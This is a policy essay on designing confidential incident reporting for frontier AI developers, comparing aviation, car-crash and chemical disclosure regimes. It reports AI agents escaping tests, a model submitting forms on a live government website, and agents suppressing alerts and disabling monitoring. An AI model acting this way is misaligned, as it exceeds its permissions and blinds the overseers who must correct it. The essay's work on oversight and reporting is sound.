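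Tesla used to withhold the crash narratives for its self-driving taxis as well, arguing that competitors could use them to judge its progress. Every other operator published theirs. In May 2026 Tesla released all 17, and Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* described them. In six of the crashes, another road user had run into a stationary Tesla. In two others, the car had got stuck and a remote operator had then driven it into a fence or a barricade. The redactions had hidden facts that helped Tesla, as well as a problem that nobody outside the company had suspected. Electrek (2026), which had often criticised the redactions, concluded that openness had made Tesla's safety record look better to the public. According to Lambert, Tesla was still withholding its driver-assistance narratives in September.

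Redaction has not kept those crashes entirely secret. Lambert has been matching reports to fatal crashes in the local news using the public fields, which include the city, month, time, road type and the car's speed. This is possible only because NHTSA decided in advance which fields a company could never withhold.

Crash counts can still mislead. NHTSA warns that it does not collect mileage, so a company with many cars will report more crashes than a company with few. Some cars send data to their maker straight after an impact, while other makers learn of a crash only if the owner complains. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* gives the example of Ford, which learned of one fatal crash from social media two weeks later. Ford was collecting data to evaluate its system, but had not designed the collection to detect crashes for the order.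 As with AI, a reporting rule that covers only what a company knows gives the company a reason to avoid finding out more. Consumer Reports wants any company with the technology to monitor its cars to have a duty to find and report crashes.

The reports can lead to repairs. NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2026 after identifying 16 crashes of cars using the Avride system, including some in which the car changed lanes into another vehicle. By late August Avride had recalled 223 vehicles to update their software, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*. Avride was among the companies that published their narratives.

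### Trade secrets in chemicals

The Toxic Substances Control Act requires chemical companies to give the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) information about their products. Companies can ask the EPA to keep trade secrets confidential, including a chemical's identity. The Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, explains that before 2016 companies could make many of these claims without giving a reason. An amendment in June 2016 changed the rules in several ways.

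- **Justification.** A company must support most claims when it files them. Some categories, such as specific production volumes, need no justification.
- **Review.** EPA must rule within 90 days on every claim that hides the identity of a chemical already on the market, and on at least a quarter of the other claims that need justification. To choose that quarter, it takes every fourth submission.
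- **Expiry.** Most claims lapse after ten years unless the company justifies them again and the agency agrees.
- **Generic names.** A company that hides a chemical's identity has to supply a less specific name that the public can see.

The law also bars companies from claiming confidentiality for some information, including health and safety studies. A company may be able to keep a chemical's identity secret, but not the results of tests of its effects on people. None of the other three systems distinguishes so clearly between information about a company's own business and information about its effects on others.

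EPA's figures show what happened once officials began to check. A "case" is a submission together with its later amendments.

| Cases received since June 2016 | By June 2019 | By October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject to review | 5,069 | 23,079 |
| All reviewed claims approved | 523 | 6,333 |
| All reviewed claims refused | 5 | 2,846 |

The earlier figures come from The National Law Review and the later ones from EPA's *Statistics for the TSCA CBI Review Program*. Among cases that EPA had approved or refused outright, refusals rose from about 1% to 31%. The figures do not show whether companies made worse claims, companies neglected the paperwork or officials became stricter. A system that accepted every claim without checking it would have kept the information in those 2,846 cases secret.

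Companies also withdrew claims voluntarily. The early figures, which the law firm Bergeson & Campbell reproduces in more detail, include 415 cases in which the submitter withdrew every claim, compared with five that EPA had refused outright by then. Some companies may have had other motives, but having to defend a claim probably made them ask whether they needed it.

EPA has fallen behind on its reviews, and officials cannot meet the 90-day limit. The agency's website listed 1,994 cases under review in January 2021 and 17,364 in December 2025. A claim stays in force during review, so a company with a weak claim benefits from the delay.

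The first confidentiality claims reached their ten-year limit in June 2026. If a company filed a claim on 1 July 2017, EPA must warn it by 2 May 2027 and the company must request an extension by 1 June, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *EPA Releases First List of Expiring TSCA CBI Claims*. If the company does nothing, EPA may publish the information from July. The Irish deferral clause normally leads to publication within five years, but this rule lets a company keep information secret for as long as EPA keeps granting extensions. The law firm Steptoe expects several thousand submissions to reach their limit by the end of 2027, so it is too early to know how many claims will lose protection.

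### Which features worked

| Outcome | Feature | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Helped | A recipient that cannot punish the reporter | Pilots sent NASA hundreds of reports a month after sending the FAA none |
| Helped | Anonymised accounts that anyone can read | NASA published them without revealing a reporter's identity |
| Helped | A short list of fields that a company may withhold | The public can still count and locate Tesla's crashes |
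| Helped | A written justification for each claim | Chemical companies withdrew every claim in 415 cases |
| Concealed | Summaries outside the public record | Surgeons saw under 1% of stapler reports |
| Concealed | Exemptions that the regulator did not announce | A former head of the FDA had never heard of them |
| Concealed | A claim that holds until somebody rules on it | Tesla withholds nearly all its driver-assistance narratives |
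| Mixed | Review by an official | EPA refused thousands of claims but built up a long queue |
| Unproven | Expiry after a fixed period | The first chemical claims expired only in 2026 |

Officials in all four industries received information that the public did not, but reporting to a regulator was not enough. The FDA knew how often surgical staplers failed, though much of its information came in periodic summaries, and doctors were still misled. The systems that did better also gave outsiders some information, such as an anonymised account, a count or a visible gap where details had been withheld.

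NASA's system also depends on the FAA and airports to act on its alerts, because it has no power to repaint a runway or correct a chart itself. Bommasani and colleagues think that existing regulators could deal with some of the dangers revealed by AI incident reports without new powers specific to AI. Where no agency has the power to act, nobody could be relied on to respond to an alert about an AI model.

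### Limits of the comparison with AI

Anonymity works in aviation because thousands of crews fly similar aircraft on similar routes. There are too few frontier developers to hide a company this way, though this is a limited problem because NASA's promise protects individuals rather than airlines. An engineer who reports a mistake at an AI company needs similar protection, but may work in a team so small that colleagues could guess who wrote the report. Small numbers also make percentages unreliable. If five companies report two incidents one year and four the next, the rate has doubled, but this is only weak evidence of a trend.

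AI systems also change much faster than aircraft or chemicals. An airliner can stay in service for decades, so a pilot can still use lessons that others learned long ago, and a chemical always remains the same substance. A developer may replace a model within months, so facts kept secret for ten years would have no practical use by the time they were released.

Incidents involving AI agents are harder still to investigate, because agents assemble their tools, data and helper programs while they run. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues consulted 23 experts for *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), which points out that the conditions behind an incident may never have existed during testing. An investigator needs the whole sequence of steps, including what the agent stored in its memory and which other systems it contacted. EU law requires companies to keep certain logs for at least six months,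 but an attacker who plants malicious instructions gradually may go unnoticed for longer. NASA can destroy a pilot's original report because the anonymised account contains the lesson, whereas the lesson from an AI agent's incident may be in the logs.

The hardest difference to overcome is that AI safety reports can contain hazardous detail. A report that two aviation charts disagreed about a holding pattern is safe for anyone to read, but one that gives a working method for getting past a model's safeguards is not. Several of the experts whom Pustozerova and colleagues consulted worried that the reporting system could leak or be attacked. The nearest precedent is chemical law, which can keep a substance's identity secret while letting its effects be published. But a health study can warn people about a chemical without explaining how to make it, whereas an explanation of what went wrong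 in an AI incident may also show readers how to repeat it.

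## What makes a confidential report truthful

When officials keep an incident report from the public, outsiders cannot notice what the developer has left out. Whether the developer tells the truth then depends largely on how much honesty would harm it and on who else could reveal the facts.

### The developer's calculation

A developer that cares only about money will report an incident if reporting costs less than hiding it. A hidden incident may never come out, so the expected cost of hiding it is the loss the developer would suffer if caught, multiplied by the chance of being caught. The developer reports if:

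cost of reporting < chance of being found out × loss if found out

All the figures in this example are invented. An AI agent escapes from a test and damages another company's systems. Reporting this would cost the developer $10 million, made up of $7 million in fines and legal claims, $2 million in business lost to bad publicity and $1 million in staff time. If the developer hides the incident, there is a 10% chance that someone finds out. It would then lose $40 million, because customers and courts punish concealment more harshly, so hiding costs $4 million on average.

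| Change to the example | Cost of reporting | Expected cost of hiding | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10 million | 10% of $40 million = $4 million | Hide |
| Secrecy: the public never sees the report | $8 million | $4 million | Hide |
| Immunity: no fines or claims over a reported incident | $3 million | $4 million | Report |
| Detection: the chance of being found out rises to 30% | $10 million | 30% of $40 million = $12 million | Report |
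| Penalties: the loss if found out triples | $10 million | 10% of $120 million = $12 million | Report |

The secrecy row applies when the regulator still tells the damaged company who was responsible, so the developer avoids only the bad publicity. Secrecy can also make hiding cheaper. Someone who notices strange activity online cannot tell whether the developer has already reported it, and so has less reason to report it themselves. If that halved the chance of being found out, the expected cost of hiding would fall to $2 million.

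A developer can also report an incident but leave out the worst part, for example by writing that the agent was loose for an hour when it was loose for three months. Suppose this misleading report costs the developer $3 million, with a 5% chance that somebody discovers the omission and the developer loses a further $40 million. The expected cost is $5 million. If regulators get better only at spotting missing reports, as in the detection row, the developer will switch from hiding incidents to filing misleading reports. A fully honest report is cheaper than a misleading one only if the chance of discovery is above 17.5%.

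Companies do not always reason like this. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how a model that Anthropic was testing filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live US State Department website after a practice version of the form failed to load. Anthropic deserves credit for reporting this to the government itself, but the applications were already in a government system where officials might have found them, so reporting may also have been the less damaging choice for the company.

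### Fines for late, false and missing reports

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in an online collection of AI legislation, sets fines of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. A large developer can be fined for failing to report an incident, missing the deadline, or making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt, which is sensible because early reports often contain honest mistakes. But developers don't have to amend their reports, so a report can become misleading without anyone having made a false statement.

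New York's RAISE Act punishes the same failures. According to IRMI, the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The EU's maximum penalty, €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, also applies to giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a formal request.

The table compares these fines with the revenue of two hypothetical developers. The smaller one is at the threshold above which California and New York classify a developer as large.

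| Law | Maximum fine | Share of $500 million in revenue | Share of $50 billion in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 0.2% | 0.002% |
| RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | 0.2%, then 0.6% | 0.002%, then 0.006% |
| EU AI Act | 3% of turnover or €15 million | About 3.4% | 3% |

The larger developer would earn back a $1 million fine in about ten minutes. Fines for separate violations add up, but even if it hid 20 reportable incidents, it would owe at most $20 million in California and $58 million in New York.

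American legislators considered much larger fines. California's legislators cut SB 53's maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to a state Assembly analysis. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that New York's maximums were originally $10 million and $30 million. An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, tied fines to the cost of computing. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* gives the limits as 10% of that cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model that cost $1 billion in computing, the limits would have been $100 million and $300 million.

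In the invented example, SB 53's maximum fine would add only $100,000 to the expected cost of hiding the incident. The EU's maximum for the larger developer is $1.5 billion, which would add $150 million. The Commission is unlikely to impose the maximum for one missing report, but a fine one-twentieth that size would make reporting cheaper than hiding.

Unlike Ireland's rules on late company returns, none of these laws charges a developer for each day a report is late. A developer that has missed its deadline may therefore think that waiting another month will cost nothing extra, although a court could treat a long delay as more severe. A daily charge would give it a reason to report late rather than not at all.

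SB 53 also lets the state fine a large developer for breaking its own published safety framework. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes a complaint by the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog. In May, OpenAI published a framework in which it promised to give each new model a risk tier in four categories, including loss of control. The watchdog found no tiers in the documents for the models OpenAI released afterwards, and alleges at least three violations. OpenAI says it is confident that it complies.

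The watchdog could compare OpenAI's promise with its later documents because both were public. Nobody outside government could check a confidential incident report this way. The watchdog's founder also points out that companies choose what goes into their frameworks, so the rule may encourage vague promises.

### Employees who know what is missing

At least a few employees usually know when a report leaves something out. If 20 people know, and each has an independent 2% chance of telling the authorities, there is a 33% chance that at least one will. In the invented example, that would be enough to make full honesty the cheapest choice. Legal protection makes each of those people more likely to speak.

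California already protected employees who told a government agency that they reasonably believed their employer had broken the law. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that this protection covers any employee who discloses that a developer failed to report a critical safety incident, because incident reporting is now a legal duty.

SB 53 adds protection for "covered employees", whose jobs involve assessing, managing or addressing the risk of such incidents. They may warn the Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable colleague about a catastrophic risk even if nobody has broken the law. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal channel, with monthly updates on what the company has done about each disclosure. The company must share the disclosures with its officers and directors every quarter, except that an officer or director accused of wrongdoing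 in a disclosure does not receive it.

Suppose a developer dismisses an engineer who made a protected disclosure. The engineer must show that the disclosure probably contributed to the dismissal. The developer then has to prove, to the higher standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the engineer anyway. If the engineer wins, the court can make the developer pay the legal fees.

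The protection has several gaps.

| Who speaks, and about what | Does California protect them? |
|---|---|
| Any employee tells the Attorney General that the company hid a critical safety incident | Yes |
| A safety engineer warns of a lawful activity that could kill 60 people in one incident | Yes, if the danger is of a type the law lists, such as loss of control |
| The same engineer warns that it could kill 40 people | Probably not |
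| A salesperson warns of the danger to 60 people | Probably not, because the job does not involve such risks |
| An outside evaluator warns about a model it tested | No |
| Any employee tells a newspaper | Not explicitly |

The threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, is very high for someone deciding whether to risk their job. It is also hard to apply, because employees often cannot estimate how many people a new kind of failure would hurt. LawAI notes that New York's general whistleblower law covers significant harm to a single person.

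The lack of protection for outsiders may matter more. Developers often hire contractors and evaluators to look for dangerous behaviour in their models, so these people can see what a report omits. The Assembly analysis records that legislators removed contractors from the bill's whistleblower protections. A contractor who works full-time for one developer might persuade a court that they count as an employee, but few would want to rely on that.

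The maximum fine for retaliation is $10,000, a hundredth of the maximum for failing to report an incident. A lawsuit by the employee could cost the company far more. LawAI also warns that companies can probably work out who made an anonymous report, and that the law does not expressly forbid them from trying.

From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must give legislators and the governor an anonymised annual report on covered employees' disclosures. They can compare it with the Office of Emergency Services' annual report on incidents. If several employees complained of hidden incidents but developers reported none, legislators would have good reason to investigate.

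### Regulators' demands for documents

A regulator that suspects an omission needs the developer's own records. In October 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* includes the agency's confirmation. Curi's (2026) *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* reports that each demand is more than 50 pages long and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies.

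The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, so its lawyers can compare what a company told customers with what its staff wrote about an incident. Curi also reports that the agency plans to question executives and send demands to other AI organisations. Those organisations' records could reveal events missing from the developers' files. *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI promised to "engage constructively".

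Consumer protection law is an indirect way to check incident reports. The FTC can compare a company's public promises about its testing with the company's files, so a company that has promised little is harder to accuse of deception.

California's Attorney General subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September as part of an investigation into the Hugging Face breach, and sued the company on 16 November. The office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint counts only 27 such incidents that OpenAI had made public, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

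The difference shows how much a regulator can learn by asking about more than the incident that made the news. It does not show that OpenAI broke its reporting duties, because many of these incidents probably fell outside the legal definitions.

The complaint also alleges that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with publicly available material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. In Boone (2026), *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, an OpenAI spokesperson disputes this, saying that the company has been transparent and has shared information with the Attorney General, and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified. No court has yet ruled on the dispute.

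The state is seeking penalties of $2,500 for each violation of its unfair competition law by each defendant. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two OpenAI entities, the total would be $400,000. If it counted a violation for every customer the company misled, the total could be enormous. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations. A court order to change its practices could cost OpenAI more than either the penalties or the lost profits.

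The Attorney General began this investigation after the Hugging Face breach became public. The Office of Emergency Services has no express power to demand the records behind a report, so an official there who doubts one would have to persuade the Attorney General to investigate. The European Commission can receive reports and demand documents, so the officials who read a report with too little detail can follow it up themselves.

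### Auditing the incident records

An outside auditor can look for omissions before anyone suspects them. Saxena reports that one of the federal bills awaiting a House vote would require audits as well as incident reports, whereas Illinois's audits do not have to check whether a developer reported every incident.

Checking the reports a developer has already filed would not reveal missing ones. Financial auditors have the same problem with unrecorded debts, and deal with it by starting from other evidence, such as suppliers' invoices, and checking that each one appears in the accounts. An auditor of AI incidents could work in a similar way:

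1. Collect signs of trouble from several sources, such as security alerts, warnings from employees and complaints from other companies.
2. Choose a random sample.
3. Find out what caused each item in the sample.
4. Check that the developer recorded every genuine incident and reported those that met the legal definition.
5. Compare the details in each report with the original logs.

An auditor can detect a large incident from a small random sample of alerts. Suppose a developer's systems produce 10,000 alerts in a year and the auditor examines 200 of them at random. If a hidden incident set off 50 alerts, the sample has about a 64% chance of including at least one of them. If it set off only one, the chance falls to 2%, so auditors should also examine the most serious alerts individually.

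AI models can interfere with this evidence. Boone reports that OpenAI found that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. An auditor who relied only on the developer's alerts would then miss the worst cases. Records that the agents cannot change, such as a cloud provider's logs of network traffic, would be a useful check.

Audits are expensive, and they give more people access to sensitive records. The developer also usually pays the auditor, who may not want to lose a client. A regulator could reduce this conflict of interest by choosing the auditor and billing the developer.

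### The dispute over immunity

Immunity can protect the person who reports, prevent the report from being used as evidence, or cover the conduct that the report describes. Suppose a developer's AI agent shuts down a hospital's booking system, costing the hospital $2 million, and an engineer writes a full report to the regulator.

| What the law protects | Effect | What the hospital can do |
|---|---|---|
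| The person | The developer cannot dismiss the engineer for reporting | Sue the developer, and use the report if it can get a copy |
| The report as evidence | Nobody can use the report against the developer in court | Sue the developer, relying on witnesses and original records |
| The conduct, against regulators | The regulator cannot fine the developer for the incident | Sue the developer |
| The conduct, against everyone | Nobody can hold the developer liable | Nothing, so it bears the $2 million loss |

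American pilots receive limited immunity from the regulator for their conduct. The EU code's rule that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing gives less protection, because it does not in itself stop anyone from using the facts in the report.

A lawsuit against OpenAI now illustrates the argument that immunity encourages candour. The company had told investigators how often it lost control of its agents, and the lawsuit included the number. In response, other developers may decide to tell officials as little as possible.

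The US government seems to be moving towards giving companies that report AI incidents immunity from regulators. In October, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told AI developers to disclose incidents immediately, and Hoefer reports that a defence official is designing the process. According to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a report by the software vendor Emergent, the task force has since urged federal agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents.

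One objection is that immunity for conduct can excuse negligence. California alleges that, in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped. If a prompt report cancelled all liability, no court would decide whether OpenAI had been negligent. A developer could also skip an expensive safeguard, knowing that it could avoid liability by filing a report.

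Giving companies immunity from private lawsuits to improve reporting would also stop victims from recovering their losses. Some Democrats in Congress want to make such lawsuits easier. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a draft House bill with this aim. EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026), which relays Reuters reporting, says the party is preparing legislation on company liability after winning both chambers in November. These plans need not conflict with the task force's. A regulator could reduce its fine for a company that reports promptly without taking away the hospital's right to sue.

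The case for protecting the person who reports is strong, because this protection brings information to officials and leaves the developer's liability unchanged. Barring the report's use as evidence is also reasonable if victims can still obtain the original logs. Otherwise, a developer could put damaging facts in a report to keep them out of court.

Immunity for conduct is much harder to justify, and better detection may make it unnecessary. In the invented example, suppose the chance of discovery is 30% for a hidden incident and 20% for an omission. Hiding the incident then costs the developer $12 million on average, a misleading report costs $11 million and an honest one costs $10 million, so the developer tells the truth even without immunity. If a regulator still wants to reward honesty with a smaller fine, the reduction should apply only to facts that the report discloses. A developer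 that admitted to one hour of a three-month escape would remain fully liable for the rest.

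## How to structure a confidential AI report

Readers of an incident report have different needs, so the design below splits each report into eight fields. The regulator reads every field as soon as the developer files it, so the second column lists only the other readers. The reviewer is a small panel that works for neither the developer nor the officials who investigate incidents.

| Field | Other readers, and when | Ground for withholding | Who checks the ground | When withholding ends |
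|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence and date | Public, within 5 working days | Revealing that the event happened would itself endanger people | Reviewer, before any delay | After 30 days unless renewed |
| Category | Public, with the date | Same as for existence | Reviewer, before any delay | After 30 days unless renewed |
| Severity | Public, with the date | None of its own | — | — |
| People affected | Those people, at once; public, as a range | Privacy, for names and identifying details only | Data protection official | Names stay private, and the regulator deletes them when it no longer needs them |
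| Model | Public, with the date | Trade secret, if the model is unreleased | Reviewer, within 30 days | On release, or after 1 year unless renewed |
| Cause | Other developers, within 30 days; public, in summary, within 90 days | A flaw that somebody could still exploit, or a trade secret | Reviewer, within 30 days | On repair or, for a trade secret, after 1 year unless renewed |
| Hazardous detail | Only specialists who need it to repair the fault | Public safety or national security | Reviewer and a technical specialist, within 30 days | No fixed end, but a new review every 2 years |
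| Remedy | People who must act, at once; public, once it works | A flaw that others have not yet repaired | Reviewer, within 30 days | On repair, or after 1 year unless renewed |

The evidence for dividing a report into fields comes from American car crash reports. Outsiders can still count and locate Tesla's crashes using the fields that no company may withhold. Most of the grounds for withholding information come from existing law, such as SB 53's rules on redacting published documents. The confidentiality periods are inferences that nobody has tested on AI incidents, so a regulator should expect to change them. The one-year period is much shorter than the ten years that American chemical companies get, because developers often replace a model within months.

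### A public index of every report

Every report would get an entry in a public index. An entry might name the developer and record that an agent left its test environment on 3 March, that staff noticed on 9 March, that the damage was below $1 million, and that the developer has withheld one passage because of an unrepaired flaw. The regulator would give each report a number, as Sidhu and colleagues propose, and the developer would put that number on every later report about the same event.

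There is some evidence that an index would help. Reporters in Brussels disagreed about whether OpenAI had filed a report about the German wiki, and American surgeons searched a public database without knowing that most stapler reports were elsewhere. The Irish companies register already works this way for exempt unlimited companies, publishing their annual returns but not their accounts.

An index can help people who already know about an incident check whether and how it was reported, though it cannot reveal an incident that nobody reported. The wiki's moderator could have searched for an entry, found none and told the regulator. An employee could check whether the company had reported that the trouble lasted three months or one hour. Such checks would make hiding an incident riskier for the developer.

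Occasionally, even revealing that an event happened could be dangerous, for instance while police are tracing a stolen model without the thieves' knowledge. The reviewer could then delay the entry for 30 days at a time. The index would still show how many entries the reviewer had delayed, so a legislator could ask why the number had risen.

### Why anonymous totals fail

California and New York plan to give legislators anonymised totals instead of an index. Suppose three developers have seven incidents in a year, and the state releases only the bottom row of this table.

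| Developer | Agents that escaped | Thefts of model weights |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 2 |
| **Total** | **5** | **2** |

B has announced that one escape was its only incident that year. A knows it had no thefts, so it can infer that both thefts happened at C. A customer choosing between A and C cannot infer this, because A has not disclosed its own figures. Anonymity has therefore revealed C's security failures to a competitor but not to customers, when a rule meant to protect trade secrets should do the reverse.

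Statisticians usually protect confidential figures with a dominance rule, such as one that blocks any total in which the two largest contributors account for more than 85%. Under that rule, the state could not release the total for either column. It could not release the overall total either, because A and C had six of the seven incidents, or about 86%.

The index therefore names the developer but protects the sensitive details. This design is an inference from the arithmetic, and its drawback is that bad publicity gives companies a reason not to report. The index would never name an employee, just as NASA never names a pilot.

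Incident counts can still mislead even when they name the developer. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, explain that a rise in reports can mean a technology has become more dangerous, more people are using it, or people are reporting more of what goes wrong. They could separate the first two explanations for self-driving cars because California collects the miles each company drives. AI developers could report the hours their agents run. If A's four incidents came from 8 million hours and C's two from 1 million, C's incident rate would be four times A's.

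Adjusting for hours of use does not correct for differences in how hard each company looks for incidents. Abraham and colleagues conclude that statistical models alone cannot settle how serious a type of incident has become. They propose that a panel of experts review the data and declare a phase, such as "rare" or "rapidly expanding", much as health agencies did during the Covid pandemic. An annual report could include such a declaration, which would be more useful than a trend line based on seven incidents.

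### Tick boxes and free text

Pustozerova and colleagues, writing about attacks on AI agents, suggest that standard reports should avoid narrative and use broad categories, each containing enough reports that none stands out. They acknowledge that broadening categories to avoid identifying companies loses distinctions that investigators need.

The difficulty is worse when there are few reports. A form with six causes, five kinds of harm and four levels of autonomy has 120 possible combinations. If developers file 40 reports in a year, at least 80 combinations will be empty, and many of the rest will contain a single report. Differential privacy, a technique that Pustozerova and colleagues mention, hides individual cases by adding random noise to published counts. If the noise were a whole number between −3 and 3, a true count of 2,000 would hardly change, but a true count of 2 could appear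 as anything from −1 to 5.

The index should still use broad categories, because readers can compare them across companies and they leave little room for dangerous detail. The regulator needs more than categories. The published narratives of Tesla's taxi crashes revealed that remote operators had driven cars into barriers, which no one designing a tick-box form would have anticipated. Pustozerova and colleagues themselves would vary the level of detail depending on whether a report is for the public, for reproducing the incident or for a court.

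Sidhu and colleagues offer a template that combines both methods. The reporter first describes what the system did, without explaining why. Suspected causes go in a separate field, with boxes for problems such as faulty data or poor oversight. For each date and each count, the reporter must state whether the figure is known, estimated or unknown. This takes almost no effort and makes an early report more honest, because a developer that doesn't know when an incident began does not have to invent a date.

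The template also records the date staff detected the incident. The gap between the start of an incident and its detection measures how well a company monitors its models, so the index should include both dates. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the "end date" in the European Commission's template could mean either the day the harm stopped or the day somebody fixed the system. A form should ask for both dates.

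### Reasons, review and expiry

For each passage it withholds, a developer would have to state the ground for withholding it, the harm that publication would cause and the event that would end the danger. For example, it could explain that a paragraph names a software tool with a flaw that its maker expects to fix by June. This would be enough because the reviewer can ask the maker and check again in June. Simply calling the passage "commercially sensitive" would not be enough. SB 53 already requires developers to justify what they withhold from published safety documents, and this rule would extend that requirement to incident reports.

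The evidence for reviewing redactions comes from chemical trade secrets, where American officials refused thousands of claims but fell far behind. To keep developers from gaining by such delays, a redaction would lapse if the reviewer missed the 30-day deadline. The developer would first get a warning and ten working days to go to court. Redactions of personal data and hazardous detail would not lapse, because a slow review should not put anyone in danger. This exception would tempt developers to call everything hazardous, so the reviewer should take those claims first.

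The case for making confidentiality expire is mostly inference, because the time limits on chemical confidentiality claims and on the Irish deferral clause are too recent to have produced much evidence. If secrecy ends by default, the developer, who knows most about the danger, must explain why it remains. Otherwise, an outsider has to request a document without knowing what is in it.

Some passages should stay confidential until a specific event rather than a fixed date. A description of a flaw, for example, becomes harmless once everyone has installed the fix, which could take a week or two years. For these passages, the developer would name the event, and the reviewer would check every three months whether it had happened. Even for a method of making a pathogen more infectious, the reviewer would reconsider confidentiality every two years, if only because scientists might have published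 the method elsewhere.

### Announcing a secret: the cryptography statement

In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The statement covers most of the eight fields while keeping most of the discovery's content secret.

| Field | What they published | What they withheld |
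|---|---|---|
| Existence and date | Two separate discoveries "in recent months" | The exact dates |
| Category | Weaknesses in the underlying mathematics | Which algorithms |
| Severity | No immediate threat to the public | How much computing an attack would need |
| People affected | Users of some current cryptography; the newer post-quantum standards are unaffected | Which systems are at risk |
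| Model | Unreleased models | Their names |
| Cause and hazardous detail | Nothing | The methods |
| Remedy | Move to the post-quantum standards | Nothing obvious |

The announcement was useful because the remedy does not depend on the secret. A bank can replace its old cryptography without knowing which part is weak. The companies had a good reason to withhold even the algorithm's name, because attackers could have used it to work out where to look.

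In July, the same company made the opposite choice. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks in detail, one on a proposed digital signature scheme called HAWK and the other on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected any system in use. Both cases involved cryptography, so the danger of publishing depended on who was relying on the algorithm. A rule keeping all cryptographic findings secret would have withheld the July results for no benefit.

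The December announcement was less well timed. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that Anthropic published a theoretical attack on encryption standards designed for the era of quantum computers on Monday 30 November, and that on Wednesday the US National Security Agency (NSA) called for faster encryption upgrades, citing private disclosures from AI companies. Cryptocurrencies plunged in the following days, and even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge how serious the threat was.

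People could not tell whether Monday's research and Wednesday's warning concerned the same discovery. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists on Thursday that the two were separate. The two companies confirmed this on Saturday. Saying so in one sentence on Wednesday could have prevented much of the confusion without helping an attacker. A notice that withholds information should therefore state what that information does not affect and what readers should do.

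Whitehouse also confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. His agency had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels, so a second government vouched for a fact that the public could not check. His confirmation is reassuring about the discovery but does not assess the reasons for secrecy. The companies consulted the US government about what to disclose and when, and nobody has published the reasoning. The companies also gave no date or event that would end the secrecy, though completing the move to the new standards would be an obvious one.

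The public may also have waited a long time. *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026) relays an Axios report that the private talks with the government began in the summer. Under the design above, the reviewer could have delayed the index entries month by month while officials prepared their advice. The index would have shown only that somebody had delayed two entries. The public would have learned very little from this, but a legislator with access to classified material would have had a reason to ask about the entries.

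### Corrections and personal data

A developer would have to correct a public field within five working days of learning that it was wrong, and the index would keep the old version visible beside the new one. The duty to update comes from the EU's code, but keeping the old version is an inference. Showing both versions would let outsiders see whether a company's first estimates were always too low.

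Personal data would go in a separate file. The main report would refer to "patient 1" or "customer 2", and only officials who had to contact these people could open the file with their names. Data protection law supports this arrangement, because it can justify withholding these people's details but not the event itself.

Separate files would also let officials follow the AI Act's deletion rule by deleting the names after a few years, while keeping the account of the incident to learn from.

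The number of people affected can sometimes identify them, as in "one patient in a village clinic", so the index would use ranges such as "fewer than 10" or "1,000 to 10,000". It should also count people who never used the product, such as the owner of the German wiki, who was not using OpenAI's agents. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the European Commission's template mainly covers users, whereas the OECD's framework for incident reports covers wider groups.

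### Routine safety assessments

Incident reports arrive unpredictably, but developers also send regulators regular assessments of the models they use internally. California collects both through the same portal, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The two should follow different rules because an assessment is due on a known date, so a public list of which developers had filed on time would reveal a missing one. Californian and New York law already set a quarterly timetable, while the list is a proposal inferred from the Irish companies register.

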